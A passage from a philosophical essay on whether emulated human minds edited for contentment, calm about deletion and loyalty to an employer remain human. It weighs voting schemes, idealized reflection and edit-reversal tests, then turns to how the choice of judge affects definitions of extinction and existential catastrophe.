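Limiting each lineage to the votes it had before its first edit would prevent that. A copy saved before the edit would cast them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a related procedure in which earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. The cutoff would also have to come before any mass copying. Otherwise the firm could make 9 million ordinary Maras, wait for them to register, and then edit them.

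The edited Maras have no say at all, since someone else votes for each of them. James Mill defended a similar arrangement in 1820, when he argued that women didn't need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. Those interests often didn't include women's, and the unedited Mara's may not include the edited one's. She might believe that deleting all 9 million would be a mercy. The power to refuse an edit is narrower than the power to vote on every law that governs the people who came out of it.

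**Separate majorities** of edited and unedited emulations would give each group a veto over the other. The Northern Ireland Assembly has a rule of this kind, and its most sensitive decisions can require majorities of both unionist and nationalist members. An edited Mara's vote would still count for only about a ninth as much as an unedited emulation's, but if the law already counted both groups as human, neither could strip the other of that status. If the law didn't count the edited as human, the unedited could block their recognition indefinitely. The existing law stays in force when the groups disagree, so whoever wrote it would largely decide who counts as human.

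Someone must also decide who counts as edited. An emulation whose only edit removed her migraines might be grouped with the 9 million Maras, where her vote would make no difference. A firm could therefore make its critics' votes ineffective by offering them a small, attractive edit.

Separate counts preserve information that a single total would hide. Suppose 200,000 of the edited Maras voted that they were no longer human. That is 2% of all the votes, too few to change the result of a combined count. But the firm had tried to produce minds that wouldn't say this, so a court should ask why so many did and whether they had something in common, such as a job or a later version of edit A.

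One suggestion on *Ideas wanted* is to replace voting with a composite representative built from some of each emulation's memories. Its makers would merge duplicate memories, so a lineage would gain almost nothing by copying itself. Nine million near-identical memories of an afternoon spent on invoices would become one. If a single Mara had noticed that she no longer hummed over her accounts, that memory would be included too. But she would lose her vote and have to trust whoever decided which memories were duplicates.

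## Would idealized reflection settle the matter?

Each of Mara's possible judges has a defect that someone could in principle repair. Her unedited original has never lived without boredom, biological jurors may benefit from their verdict, and copies of one woman make the same mistakes. Many philosophers would ask instead what these judges would say if they knew everything relevant and reasoned without error. On this view, Mara is still human if an ideal judge would say she is, even if nobody alive is a good judge.

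### How to improve a judge

John Stuart Mill used a modest version of this idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is better, he would ask people who had experienced both and go by the majority if they disagreed. Under this test, a contented fool can't judge whether he lives better than Socrates, because he has tried only one of the two lives.

The edited Mara seems to qualify as one of Mill's judges, since she remembers being bored by invoices and now enjoys them, while her original has known only the boredom. But Mill didn't count the choice of the many people who start with high enthusiasms and sink into laziness as they age, because he thought they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they settled for the lower ones. The original could say the same about the edited Mara. To apply Mill's rule, a court would first have to decide whether edit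 A destroyed a valuable capacity or cured a nuisance.

Later philosophers imagined an improved judge instead of looking for an experienced one. In 1986, Peter Railton described a traveler named Lonnie who feels miserable and wants a glass of milk because it reminds him of home, but he is dehydrated and milk will make him worse. Railton then imagined Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want, which is clear fluids. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. By valuing a thing, he meant wanting to want it. He left open whether everyone would end up with the same values.

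In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a procedure that a real person can at least begin. She starts with the moral judgments she is surest of, leaving out any she made while upset or frightened, or when she stood to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that fit those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and she continues until nothing needs changing. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

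In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone at once while looking for a goal to give a very powerful AI. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the basic step with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A, when you know the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help him, so you imagine what he would choose if he knew what you know, and give him box B. For humanity as a whole, the AI would predict what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and had the characters we wish we had. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to the conditions. The AI would act on these predictions to the extent that most existing humans, improved in this way, would want the same things.

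Most of these proposals are about what is good or what people want, so they apply to Mara's case only insofar as "human" is an evaluative word, or one whose meaning people are still choosing. If being human depends on how a mind works, the ideal judge is just an investigator with all the evidence.

### What one mind can take in

To compare Mara's two lives fairly, the ideal judge would need to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel asked in 1994 how one mind could learn that about very different lives. If it lived them in turn and remembered them all, its memories of the earlier lives would change what the later ones were like. Someone who remembers a career in the city can't find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. The judge could instead forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted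 that anyone who suddenly held so many lives in mind could compare them sensibly.

Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995. A person's character affects which facts strike her and how much they move her, so she can't reach a verdict from information alone. To appreciate both perspectives, the judge would have to share the edited Mara's devotion to the firm and the original Mara's dread of that devotion, and she can't do both at the same time. A judge with no particular character would not be Mara. The more we change Mara so that she can appreciate both perspectives, the less clear it is why her opinion should bind the woman we started with.

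Sobel added that a fully informed self might see our ordinary lives as we see life after a severe brain injury, and might even think we would be better off dead. Such a judge could have a low opinion of both Maras.

Idealizing a judge also changes her far more than the firm changed Mara. If three edits put Mara's humanity in doubt, then the humanity of a mind that remembers a thousand lives and never makes a mistake is surely in doubt too. Such a mind might still be reliable at judging who is human, as a doctor can recognize an illness she has never had. But biological humans and emulations could reasonably ask what entitles it to decide which of them are human.

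### Why idealize at all?

In his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked what justifies appealing to ideal conditions. Someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch is a better judge of the time because there is a correct time, and those conditions make the person more likely to get it right. Anyone who thinks that our responses *make* things valuable can't justify ideal conditions in this way, because on that view there is no independent truth for the judge to detect. Enoch suspects that philosophers who hold this view add the conditions only to avoid embarrassing results.

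If there is a fact about whether Mara's mind still works as a human mind does, we have good reason to want a well-informed judge. But the judge's verdict is only evidence of that fact, and we could check it against other evidence. If people are instead still settling what "human" should mean, someone has to explain why the choices of an imaginary, improved population should replace those of the people who will use the word.

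There is a reason to correct factual mistakes that doesn't depend on any hidden truth about value. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants gin is about to drink petrol by mistake. He would want us to correct him, and so would Fred. Mara's judges are in the same position if they have believed a false account of what edit C does, because they meant to judge the real edit.

But this justifies only a limited kind of idealization. The edited Mara can read the engineers' notes, learn exactly how they installed her desire to serve, and still want to serve without making any factual mistake. To change her mind, we would have to decide that some of her desires should give way to others, and we can't learn which from the notes.

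### Two starting points

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that the many ways to idealize a person may lead to different values. Even the order in which someone learns things could matter. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who wants to know her ideal values has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it, and she will answer differently before and after reading it.

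Someone might choose a method of reflection based on her present opinions, but she may be torn between methods or choose one she would later regret. She might instead choose the method her ideal self would recommend, but she can't identify her ideal self until she has chosen a method. Requiring that she approve of the method after using it doesn't help much, because thorough brainwashing would also leave her grateful for it.

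With Mara the difficulty starts earlier, because there are two versions of her to idealize. Suppose each works toward reflective equilibrium. The original Mara is sure that nobody's love for her sister should come second to an accounting firm because an engineer made that change. She settles on the principle that a human being's deepest attachments grow out of her own life. The edited Mara is sure that nuns and devoted nurses are fully human, and she settles on the principle that anyone who remembers a human life and cares about others is human. Each can answer the other's examples and keep her own view consistent, and Rawls did not claim that everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

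His rule excludes judgments by people who stand to gain. That might seem to disqualify the edited Mara, since she wants whatever helps her employer, but it would also exclude the original if she would get her job back after a verdict of "not human", and most of the biological jurors for the same reason.

Edit C may also have altered the reasoning that idealization is meant to improve. If Mara wants above all to serve the firm, she will probably look harder for flaws in arguments against it. An idealizer could correct that, since uneven scrutiny is a recognizable error. Correcting the weight she gives loyalty when it conflicts with independence is harder, because valuing loyalty highly isn't an error in logic.

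How much reflection can do depends on how deep the change goes. Put each Mara's opinion on a scale from 0, certain that the edited one isn't human, to 100, certain that she is. The original starts at 10 and the edited Mara at 90. Suppose that each year of reflection moves a person halfway from her present opinion to the one her own standards best support. (The numbers are invented.)

If the edit changed only Mara's opinion, she and the original still share the same standards, which we can suppose support an opinion of 40. After five years of reflection, the original is at about 39 and the edited Mara at about 42, so they nearly agree. But if the edit changed her standards so that they support 85, she will be at about 85 after five years, while the original is still near 39. After another thousand years they would still be 45 points apart. Watching them reflect would therefore help show whether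 the edit changed her standards or only her opinion, even if it didn't show which of them was right.

We could refuse to idealize any desire that the firm installed. But if we remove everything the firm put in and restore what it took out, we are idealizing the unedited Mara. Someone might defend that choice on the grounds that the history of Mara's desires arguably affects whether they are her own. That defense is reasonable, but it is an argument for letting the unedited Mara judge, and we have to make it before any idealized reflection can begin.

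The same problem arises for humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky's later version extrapolates the wishes of "currently existing humans". Before an AI could use that method to decide whether 9 million edited Maras are human, its makers would have to decide whether to count the Maras among those humans. Including them might reverse the answer, since the method depends on what most of the people included would want.

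### Ten thousand years or a few months

Some philosophers hope that enough time would resolve disagreements like this one. In 2018 William MacAskill described a *long reflection*, a period in which a secure civilization works out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. He suggested that 10 billion people might spend 10,000 years on it. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) is an essay in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle rapid progress in AI. Torges reports that people in the field now take seriously the idea that the reflection could take weeks or months, because AI systems would do most of the thinking.

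Torges thinks the shorter estimates confuse *learning* with *becoming*. Learning means acquiring more accurate beliefs, and AI can speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what you value, which takes experience and practice. An AI could simulate a wiser version of you and report that she values some crystalline structure above everything else. You still wouldn't value it, because you would know her conclusion without having gone through the reflection that led to it.

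If the unedited Mara learns from a computer that a century of reflection would lead her to call the edited Mara human, she has a reason to reconsider. But she hasn't reached that verdict yet, and she might reasonably ask what would happen to her during that century.

A forecast could also bring about what it predicts. Forethought points out in a footnote to the essay that several different predictions about a person might each come true if she heard it. For example, she might grow cynical if told she would, or generous if told that instead. Whoever picks the prediction then makes the choice for her. The edited Mara is unusually susceptible to this, because if the firm endorsed a forecast that she would end up confident of her own humanity, she would have a motive to make it true.

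Torges says becoming happens on the timescale of a human life. But an emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological brain could live through 10,000 years of experience in ten years. The people waiting for it would still have to decide whether to accept its conclusions. Torges expects selves who had reflected for thousands of years to seem extremely alien to us, and isn't convinced we should hand control to them. After 10,000 years, even the unedited Mara might have changed so much through experience alone that people would ask whether she was still human.

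### Hoping for agreement

None of this would matter much if every reasonable way of reflecting led to the same verdict. A court could then start from either Mara or her sister and get the same answer. There is some reason to hope for this, because many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people who disagree about edit A may only be guessing differently about what else disappears along with boredom, and a good study would settle that.

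In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same moral view. People with very different values all want health and wealth now, because these are useful for almost any purpose. But they may disagree more once technology lets them pursue exactly what they value. People also conform to avoid conflict. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against polygamy after the US government had put heavy pressure on the church.

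People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move further apart as they do more. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions will still be close together after ten meters, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some people might upload their minds and then modify themselves into very different forms, which would give their values much more room to diverge.

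They also note that moral progress has often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, as enslaved people and women did. Chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that truly enjoy serving and never complain. This weakens the hope that society will correct its mistakes about the edited Maras as it corrected earlier ones. The nine million bookkeepers are content and won't protest, so any objection would have to come from critics.

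Even universal agreement might not settle the matter. Torges argues, in another footnote to the Forethought newsletter essay, that if every simulation of a person reached the same conclusion, that would show what she would eventually think, but not that this later self has authority over her now. The argument is strongest when the question is what she should care about. But if being human is a factual matter, agreement among investigators who began with different opinions and used different methods would be good evidence that their answer was true.

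A less ambitious reply is to look for a procedure that people with different starting points can accept before they know the result. The two Maras might agree that each may question the other, that the firm must hand over its deletion log, and that neither may add new copies of herself to the panel. Their agreement would have some value because either could lose under it. However, the edited Mara will probably accept whatever procedure the firm likes, so her agreement mostly shows that the firm expects to win. If the firm accepts a procedure in advance and then loses, it has little basis for objecting.

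Courts could also treat a verdict as settled only when it holds for every reasonable starting point, and leave the rest open. People already treat vague words this way. They can agree that some men are clearly bald and others aren't, without knowing exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Yudkowsky was similarly cautious in 2004, when he wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to block an action than to require one.

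Idealized reflection would probably settle the easy cases. The original Mara, the edited Mara and the jurors could all agree that an emulation whose only edit removed her migraines is still human. They might also agree that a mind with nothing left but a wish to process ledgers is not. They might agree about Edit A once they knew its side effects. They would probably still disagree about Edit C, since the two Maras weigh loyalty differently.

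People who disagree about the long-term future may have similar common ground. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, that a great future keeps recognizably human values, with the view that it must differ radically from humanity today. Supporters of both want to avoid obvious catastrophes from AI, though they may disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards.

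The method needs a list of reasonable starting points, and a firm could try to influence the list. By adding one mind that calls every edited emulation human, the firm could prevent a unanimous verdict of "not human". It couldn't produce a unanimous verdict of "human" in the same way, because the original could still object. But if the firm may keep running and deleting its copies while the matter is unsettled, it would benefit from permanent disagreement. A court should therefore finalize the list before the edits begin, and decide separately how to treat minds whose status is in doubt.

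### Edit her, wait a year and change her back

A copyable mind could come closer to Mill's ideal judge than any biological person can. If the unedited Mara agreed, an independent laboratory could copy her, apply the edits to the copy, and let the copy live and work for a year. The laboratory would then reverse the edits, leave the copy's memories of the year intact, and ask the copy whether she had still been human during that year.

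The restored Mara would know things that no other judge knows, because she remembers the year without boredom and has her old feelings back. The original can only guess at such a year, and the edited Mara can't feel what she has lost. The restored Mara might remember that she stopped humming over her accounts in April without noticing. She might also report that she laughed and loved her sister as much as ever, and that she had been wrong to expect a hollow life. Since the original first rejected the edits, a change of mind in their favor would be impressive.

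Some people already alternate between two states. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a drummer he called Ray, whose Tourette's syndrome gave him violent tics but also quick wit and wild musical improvisation. The drug haloperidol stopped the tics but left him slower and duller. Ray eventually took it during the working week and went without it at weekends. He knew both ways of living and preferred not to give up either. He could choose when to live each way without deciding whether one of the two Rays was less human. The restored Mara might likewise learn much more from a year's experience about whether the edited life was good than about whether it was human.

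The reversal would also bring back her old biases. She would again be attached to the traits she started with, and might reject the edited life for that reason alone. Like the former colostomy patients, she might remember the year with more horror than she had felt at the time. She could remember having been devoted to the firm but might no longer feel the appeal of that devotion, as someone long out of love may not feel what she once saw in an old boyfriend. Rosati's difficulty remains, because a judge must have some character when she gives her verdict, and by reversing the edit the laboratory has chosen the original one.

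A second copy could test for this by starting out edited, living unedited for a year, and then having the edits put back. Medical researchers do something similar in a *crossover trial*, in which every patient receives both treatments but the order varies between patients.

| Verdict of the copy who ends unedited | Verdict of the copy who ends edited | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The edited Mara is human | The edited Mara is human | The edits left her human, unless both copies share a mistake |
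| She isn't human | She isn't human | The edits took away something that both copies can recognize |
| She isn't human | She is human | Each prefers the state she is in now |
| She is human | She isn't human | The reversal may have failed, or each may admire what she no longer has |

This works best for edits A and B, which give neither copy a strong reason to favor the firm. Under edit C, the copy who ends up edited will probably call herself human whatever she has learned, so the court would learn much from her only if she complained. The laboratory could also keep a third copy unedited and have her do the same work for a year. If she ended up as horrified as the first copy, the horror would come more from the ledgers than from the edits.

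Engineers might not be able to fully undo an edit and keep the memories formed after it. An emulation's values and memories both depend on its connection strengths, and a year of living as an edited mind would change many connections that the engineers never touched. If they restored only the ones they had edited, some habits of devotion might survive and influence her verdict. If they restored more, they could erase parts of the year she was supposed to describe. They could test their method by reversing an edit after one minute and comparing the result with the saved original, but that would show little about reversing one after a year.

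The copy who lives through the year is also a person, if emulations are, and she might not want to change back. The original agreed to the reversal before the copy existed. A year later, the copy may have friends who know only the edited Mara, and projects that her restored self would drop. If the laboratory reverses the edits anyway, it does to her much of what the firm did to the original. If it lets her refuse, the court may hear only from copies who were willing to go back, perhaps because they liked the year least. Under edit C, the firm could determine whether she agrees by telling her which answer it prefers.

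## How does the choice of judge change what counts as extinction or catastrophe?

Suppose the firm's methods spread until emulations do all the work on Earth. Biological humans have fewer and fewer children, and the last of them dies peacefully in old age. Trillions of minds copied from human brains carry on. Some people would say humanity had gone extinct, and others that it had moved into computers. If all those minds also have Mara's edits, the answer depends on who decides whether the edits left them human.

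Several philosophers have proposed definitions of extinction and catastrophe that are relevant to this case. Most depend on someone's opinion of what is valuable, but the philosophers don't always say whose opinion they mean.

### Whose idea of a good future?

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the most influential definition of an *existential risk*, as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Emulations are intelligent and come from Earth, so by this definition a world of edited Maras would not count as extinction. It could still be a catastrophe if the edits had curtailed that potential, but that depends on which futures are desirable. Bostrom calls a future a "shriek" if it achieves only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable, such as a world that reflects the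 wishes of a single selfish emulation. He concedes that nobody can identify the shrieks without knowing what "desirable" means.

He also shows that what counts as an existential disaster can depend on whose desires we consider. Many people alive today want to live to see a better future. If "desirable" means desirable to them, even a smooth transition to a wonderful world 80 years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died first. Bostrom leaves this problem unsolved.

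Shulman adopts Bostrom's definition and comes closer to naming a judge. He warns of a new population that earlier generations would find "utterly devoid of value." But by then those generations would be dead or stored on disks, so they would have to judge the new minds in advance, without having met them.

Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him explaining that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he would count them as part of humanity. Edits A and B seem to leave Mara a moral agent, but edit C may not. After edit C, she could understand an argument that her employer is cheating its customers and still help the employer, because serving it matters more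 to her. A world of such Maras has lost what Ord wants to protect if a moral agent must be able to act on moral reasons, but not if understanding them is enough.

Finneron-Burns has a stricter definition, under which humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Humanity would therefore end if emulations replaced us, however well they lived. It would also end if our species survived but a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or everyone's life became wretched. She includes bodies because, borrowing an idea from Williams, she thinks it matters to us that our own kind reasons, has culture and flourishes. That makes present-day humans the judges. Emulations might feel the same kinship with one another and define humanity to include themselves.

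Émile Torres makes the role of the judge easier to see. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three kinds of extinction:

- *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
- *Final extinction* happens if our species disappears and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction* happens if we have successors but they lack something "that one considers to be very important".

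In the world of edited Maras, terminal extinction has happened and final extinction hasn't. Whether normative extinction has happened depends on who is judging. The unedited Mara would say her successors have lost their independence, while the edited Mara would say nothing important is missing.

An earlier paper, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015), tries to build the judge into the definition. Torres imagines that we slowly evolve into a wiser and kinder species. Under a definition that protects only *Homo sapiens*, this would be a disaster. Torres then imagines that the first emulation is a copy of a religious extremist. Its copies become superintelligent, kill everyone else, colonize space and live happily. Bostrom's wording doesn't seem to cover this disaster, since intelligent life survives and achieves a great deal. Torres tentatively suggests that an existential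 risk should be a threat to our current population or to "any future population that we care about". This gives the expected answer in both cases, but only if we settle beforehand who "we" are, since the extremist's copies also care about their own population.

People can also agree that we should avoid human extinction but want opposite things. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Someone who accepts that usage could oppose human extinction while working to replace our species with such descendants.

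Torres holds an *equivalence view*, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so Torres can judge an extinction without deciding whether Mara is human. If the last biological humans died peacefully after choosing not to have children, their disappearance would not be bad on this view, whatever the emulations are like. The dispute over Mara's humanity matters much more on a *further-loss view*, which holds that extinction is also bad because of what the future will lack. Someone who holds that view has to decide whether the emulations supply what would otherwise be missing.

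### A tenth of a point

In June 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan asked Robin Hanson to rate three situations from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is, the age of ems described in Hanson's book, and the same age of ems if it ended in human extinction within a year of ordinary time (Econlib, 2016).

Hanson assumed that Caplan was asking about the value of the whole future, so he changed the first situation to one in which nobody ever develops emulations or any other AI and humans eventually die out naturally. He rated that 2. He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of going further, and a 4.9 to the same situation if biological humans died out a year later. Losing every biological human therefore lowered his rating by a thirtieth as much as reaching the em stage raised it.

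Caplan replied on Econlib that Hanson was treating imminent human extinction as a minor downside of progress. Caplan didn't expect robots to wipe out mankind, but said that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and not even an infinite population of ems would make up for it. Hanson answered in the comments that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. He also said Caplan's horror made sense only to people who thought a creature had to be made of particular atoms to be conscious or to matter.

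Hanson is right that a small fraction of an enormous total can be enormous, but the fraction is small because ems supply nearly all the value in his total. If ems are worth nothing, his third future is one in which everyone dies next year. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan points out that Hanson's analysis tacitly treats ems as "just as human as you or me", and says that a truly neutral author would have spent about half the book on biological humans.

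They had also argued about how likely the third future was. Hanson thought biological humans might live on as retirees, because ems who shared their laws and financial system might be reluctant to rob or kill them. In an earlier exchange on Econlib, Caplan objected that ems live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, the chance that at least one of 100 generations does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Hanson replied that he had never meant to offer that much reassurance.

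Neither Caplan nor Hanson rated a future full of willing servants. Caplan came closest, predicting that people would copy the most "robot-like" workers and treat them as slaves. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan* that most of his forecasts, such as low wages and rapid growth, hardly depend on how robot-like the ems are, at least within the normal human range. That may be true of wages, but edit C may well take Mara outside that range, and someone who thinks a future's value depends on people running their own lives would have to rate a world of edited Maras separately.

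### Four futures

The table covers four versions of the world described at the start, in which biological humans have died out peacefully. In each version, every running emulation has the edits named at the top of the column. The unedited originals are copies saved before the edits, and the biological humans gave their verdict before they died out. The entries are guesses based on how each judge would probably reason about whether the population is human.

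| Judge | No edits | Edit A | Edits A and B | Edits A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited minds | There are none to ask | Human: they remember their old lives and feel no loss | Human: they think of their calm as wisdom | Human, unless their employers would rather they said otherwise |
| Unedited originals | Human: the population is just like them | Unknown: they have enjoyed absorbing afternoons, but never a life without boredom | Unknown: some will see Stoics, others people who let themselves be killed | Not human: an employer now comes before everyone they love |
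| Biological humans | Unknown: surveys have asked whether people survive uploading, not whether they stay human | Unknown, but probably the same as for no edits, since outsiders care less about traits like boredom | Unknown: they may admire the calm or be horrified by the deletions | Probably not human: outsiders care a great deal about changed loyalties |
| Majority of emulations | Human: they are voting on themselves | Human: every voter has edit A | Human: every voter has both edits | Human, unless their employers want a different result |
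| Idealized reflection | Probably human, unless that takes a human body | Probably human, if nothing else disappeared with boredom | Unknown: it depends on whether dread of death is part of being human or only a burden | Unknown: the two Maras may never agree, however long they reflect |

The judges disagree most about the world where everyone has all three edits. The edited minds are the most likely to call its population human, and they are the only judges still running, so a vote would include only them. They would find no evidence of a catastrophe in their own feelings, and they would have little reason to wake an original who might tell them about one.

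If everybody had Edit C, it would be hard to see who benefits, whether or not the edited minds are human. Mara wants above all to serve her firm, and its directors would want the same. Trillions of minds could work devotedly for companies in which nobody has any other purpose.

The unedited emulations have the best claim to be human but may have the worst lives. If employers still delete copies after each task, trillions of people who are bored by their work will face the deletion they dread every day. Humanity would have ended in that world by Finneron-Burns's standard, even if emulations had bodies, because nobody would be flourishing. Edits A and B would relieve much of this misery, so a policy of keeping everyone as human as possible could be very cruel.

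Some theories would make the successors' interests the standard. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, formulates a principle that we should direct human enhancement toward creating posthumans whose existence is substantially more valuable than ours. He points out that human extinction might then be in posthumanity's best interests, and raises objections that he thinks make the principle unattractive. Applied to edited minds, the principle would also share the weakness of Pettigrew's averaging, because a firm can choose what the successors it creates will want.

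In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. Edit C changes those attachments. If the unedited Mara wants humanity to continue for the sake of her sister's grandchildren, the firm could weaken that reason by making her care more about its accounts.

### Two ways to be wrong

A court could rule that a population is human after it has stopped being human. Nobody would then look for what the population had lost, and employers might delete the last unedited copies to save storage. The court could also wrongly rule that a population is not human, and owners could use that ruling to justify making its members work without pay or deleting them at will.

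History contains many more examples of people drawing the boundary too narrowly than too broadly. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, says that Western philosophers began with a narrow idea of who matters morally, overestimating what it takes to matter and underestimating who has it, and have gradually corrected both errors. This history is a good reason to worry about mistreating Mara, but weaker evidence about which mistake a court is more likely to make. Nobody has yet edited a whole population, and historians would find no protests from a population that had lost something without noticing.

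A correct verdict of "not human" could do the same harm as a mistaken one, since moral status doesn't depend on being human. The practical solution is not to base the rules for treating those with edited minds on that verdict.

Researchers can already discuss minds like Mara's without calling them human. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. It asked the experts to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, make comparable moral status part of what "human" means. Someone who uses the word their way and hears that the edited Maras aren't human might conclude that they matter less.

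It would be safer to base each right on what it protects. Mara needs protection from pain if she can feel pain, and control of her savings if she has plans for them. Some decisions would still depend on whether she is human. A government might run a town of biological volunteers purely to keep humanity going. Closing it could cause human extinction if the edited emulations aren't human, but if they are, humanity would continue without the town.

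Protecting the edited Maras could also make the first error harder to correct. If nobody may delete them, they will keep using hardware that could have run unedited minds. But a court could forbid their employer both to delete its 9 million edited Maras and to make more.

### Acting before anyone agrees

Shulman suggests selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations for benevolence while there is still time to influence them. This might prevent some of the worst futures, but it uses much the same methods as the firm, and whoever decides which emulations are benevolent becomes the judge.

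Another approach is to store unedited copies of minds. If a later generation decided that edit C had been a disaster, it could start again from those copies, so an otherwise permanent loss might last only a century. The archive would need copies of many different people, including people who had refused to let an employer edit them, so that it didn't preserve only those who were willing to be edited.

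Biological humans might be recoverable too. One of Caplan's readers asked whether people could go extinct once ems existed, since making sperm and egg cells and assembling a human genome should be easier than scanning a brain. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to persist, so the archive should hold many genomes. It should also hold our books, music and films, because the species could survive while much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Finneron-Burns discusses an example of this from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from nothing, without knowing that an earlier one existed.

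Edited custodians might sincerely see no reason to open an archive of original minds, which would make it useless. The founders could require the archive to wake a few originals every decade, show them the world, and give them the power to restart others. Those originals would wake among strangers and have to judge a civilization, so they should agree to this before being stored.

A society could also prefer reversible edits. Edit A could wear off after each shift, so that Mara would decide every evening, with her boredom back, whether to take it again. A laboratory could use the edit-and-reverse test to check that the edit was gone. Edit B needs an extra safeguard because it makes Mara calm about deletion, and no one can reverse an edit in a deleted copy. Employers should have to pause and store such copies instead of deleting them.

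Rules like these cost money, so a firm that followed them would lose business to one that made edit A permanent. Rival countries would therefore have to enforce the rules together. Shulman describes how each country might contribute copies of an emulation it trusted to joint inspection teams, and regularly reset the copies to a saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. He also warns that an organization able to watch everyone this closely could create a permanent tyranny. The inspectors would therefore need a narrow task, such as checking that the archives were intact and that temporary edits had worn off.

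Forecasters could help by judging different outcomes separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent human disempowerment, because one can happen without the others. For example, people could be alive and prosperous but have lost all influence over the long-term future. A forecaster could describe the four futures similarly, again assuming that employers delete copies after each task.

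| | No edits | Edit A | Edits A and B | Edits A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | No biological humans; emulations with unaltered human minds | No biological humans; emulations that are never bored | No biological humans; emulations that are never bored and don't dread deletion | No biological humans; emulations that put their employers first |
| Welfare | Probably poor: dull work and daily dread | Better at work, but the dread remains | Little distress, but very short lives | They report contentment, which is hard to check; lives are still very short |
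| Autonomy | Their desires are their own, but others control the hardware | Depends on whether each mind chose the edit | As for edit A, but they are less likely to resist deletion | Badly impaired, since employers designed their strongest desire |

Separate entries don't remove every disagreement. Someone must still decide how much to trust the edited minds' reports of contentment, and people who think autonomy depends only on how a mind works now would fill in the last row differently. But Hanson and Caplan could both accept that every future in the table has no biological humans, and then argue about how much that matters.
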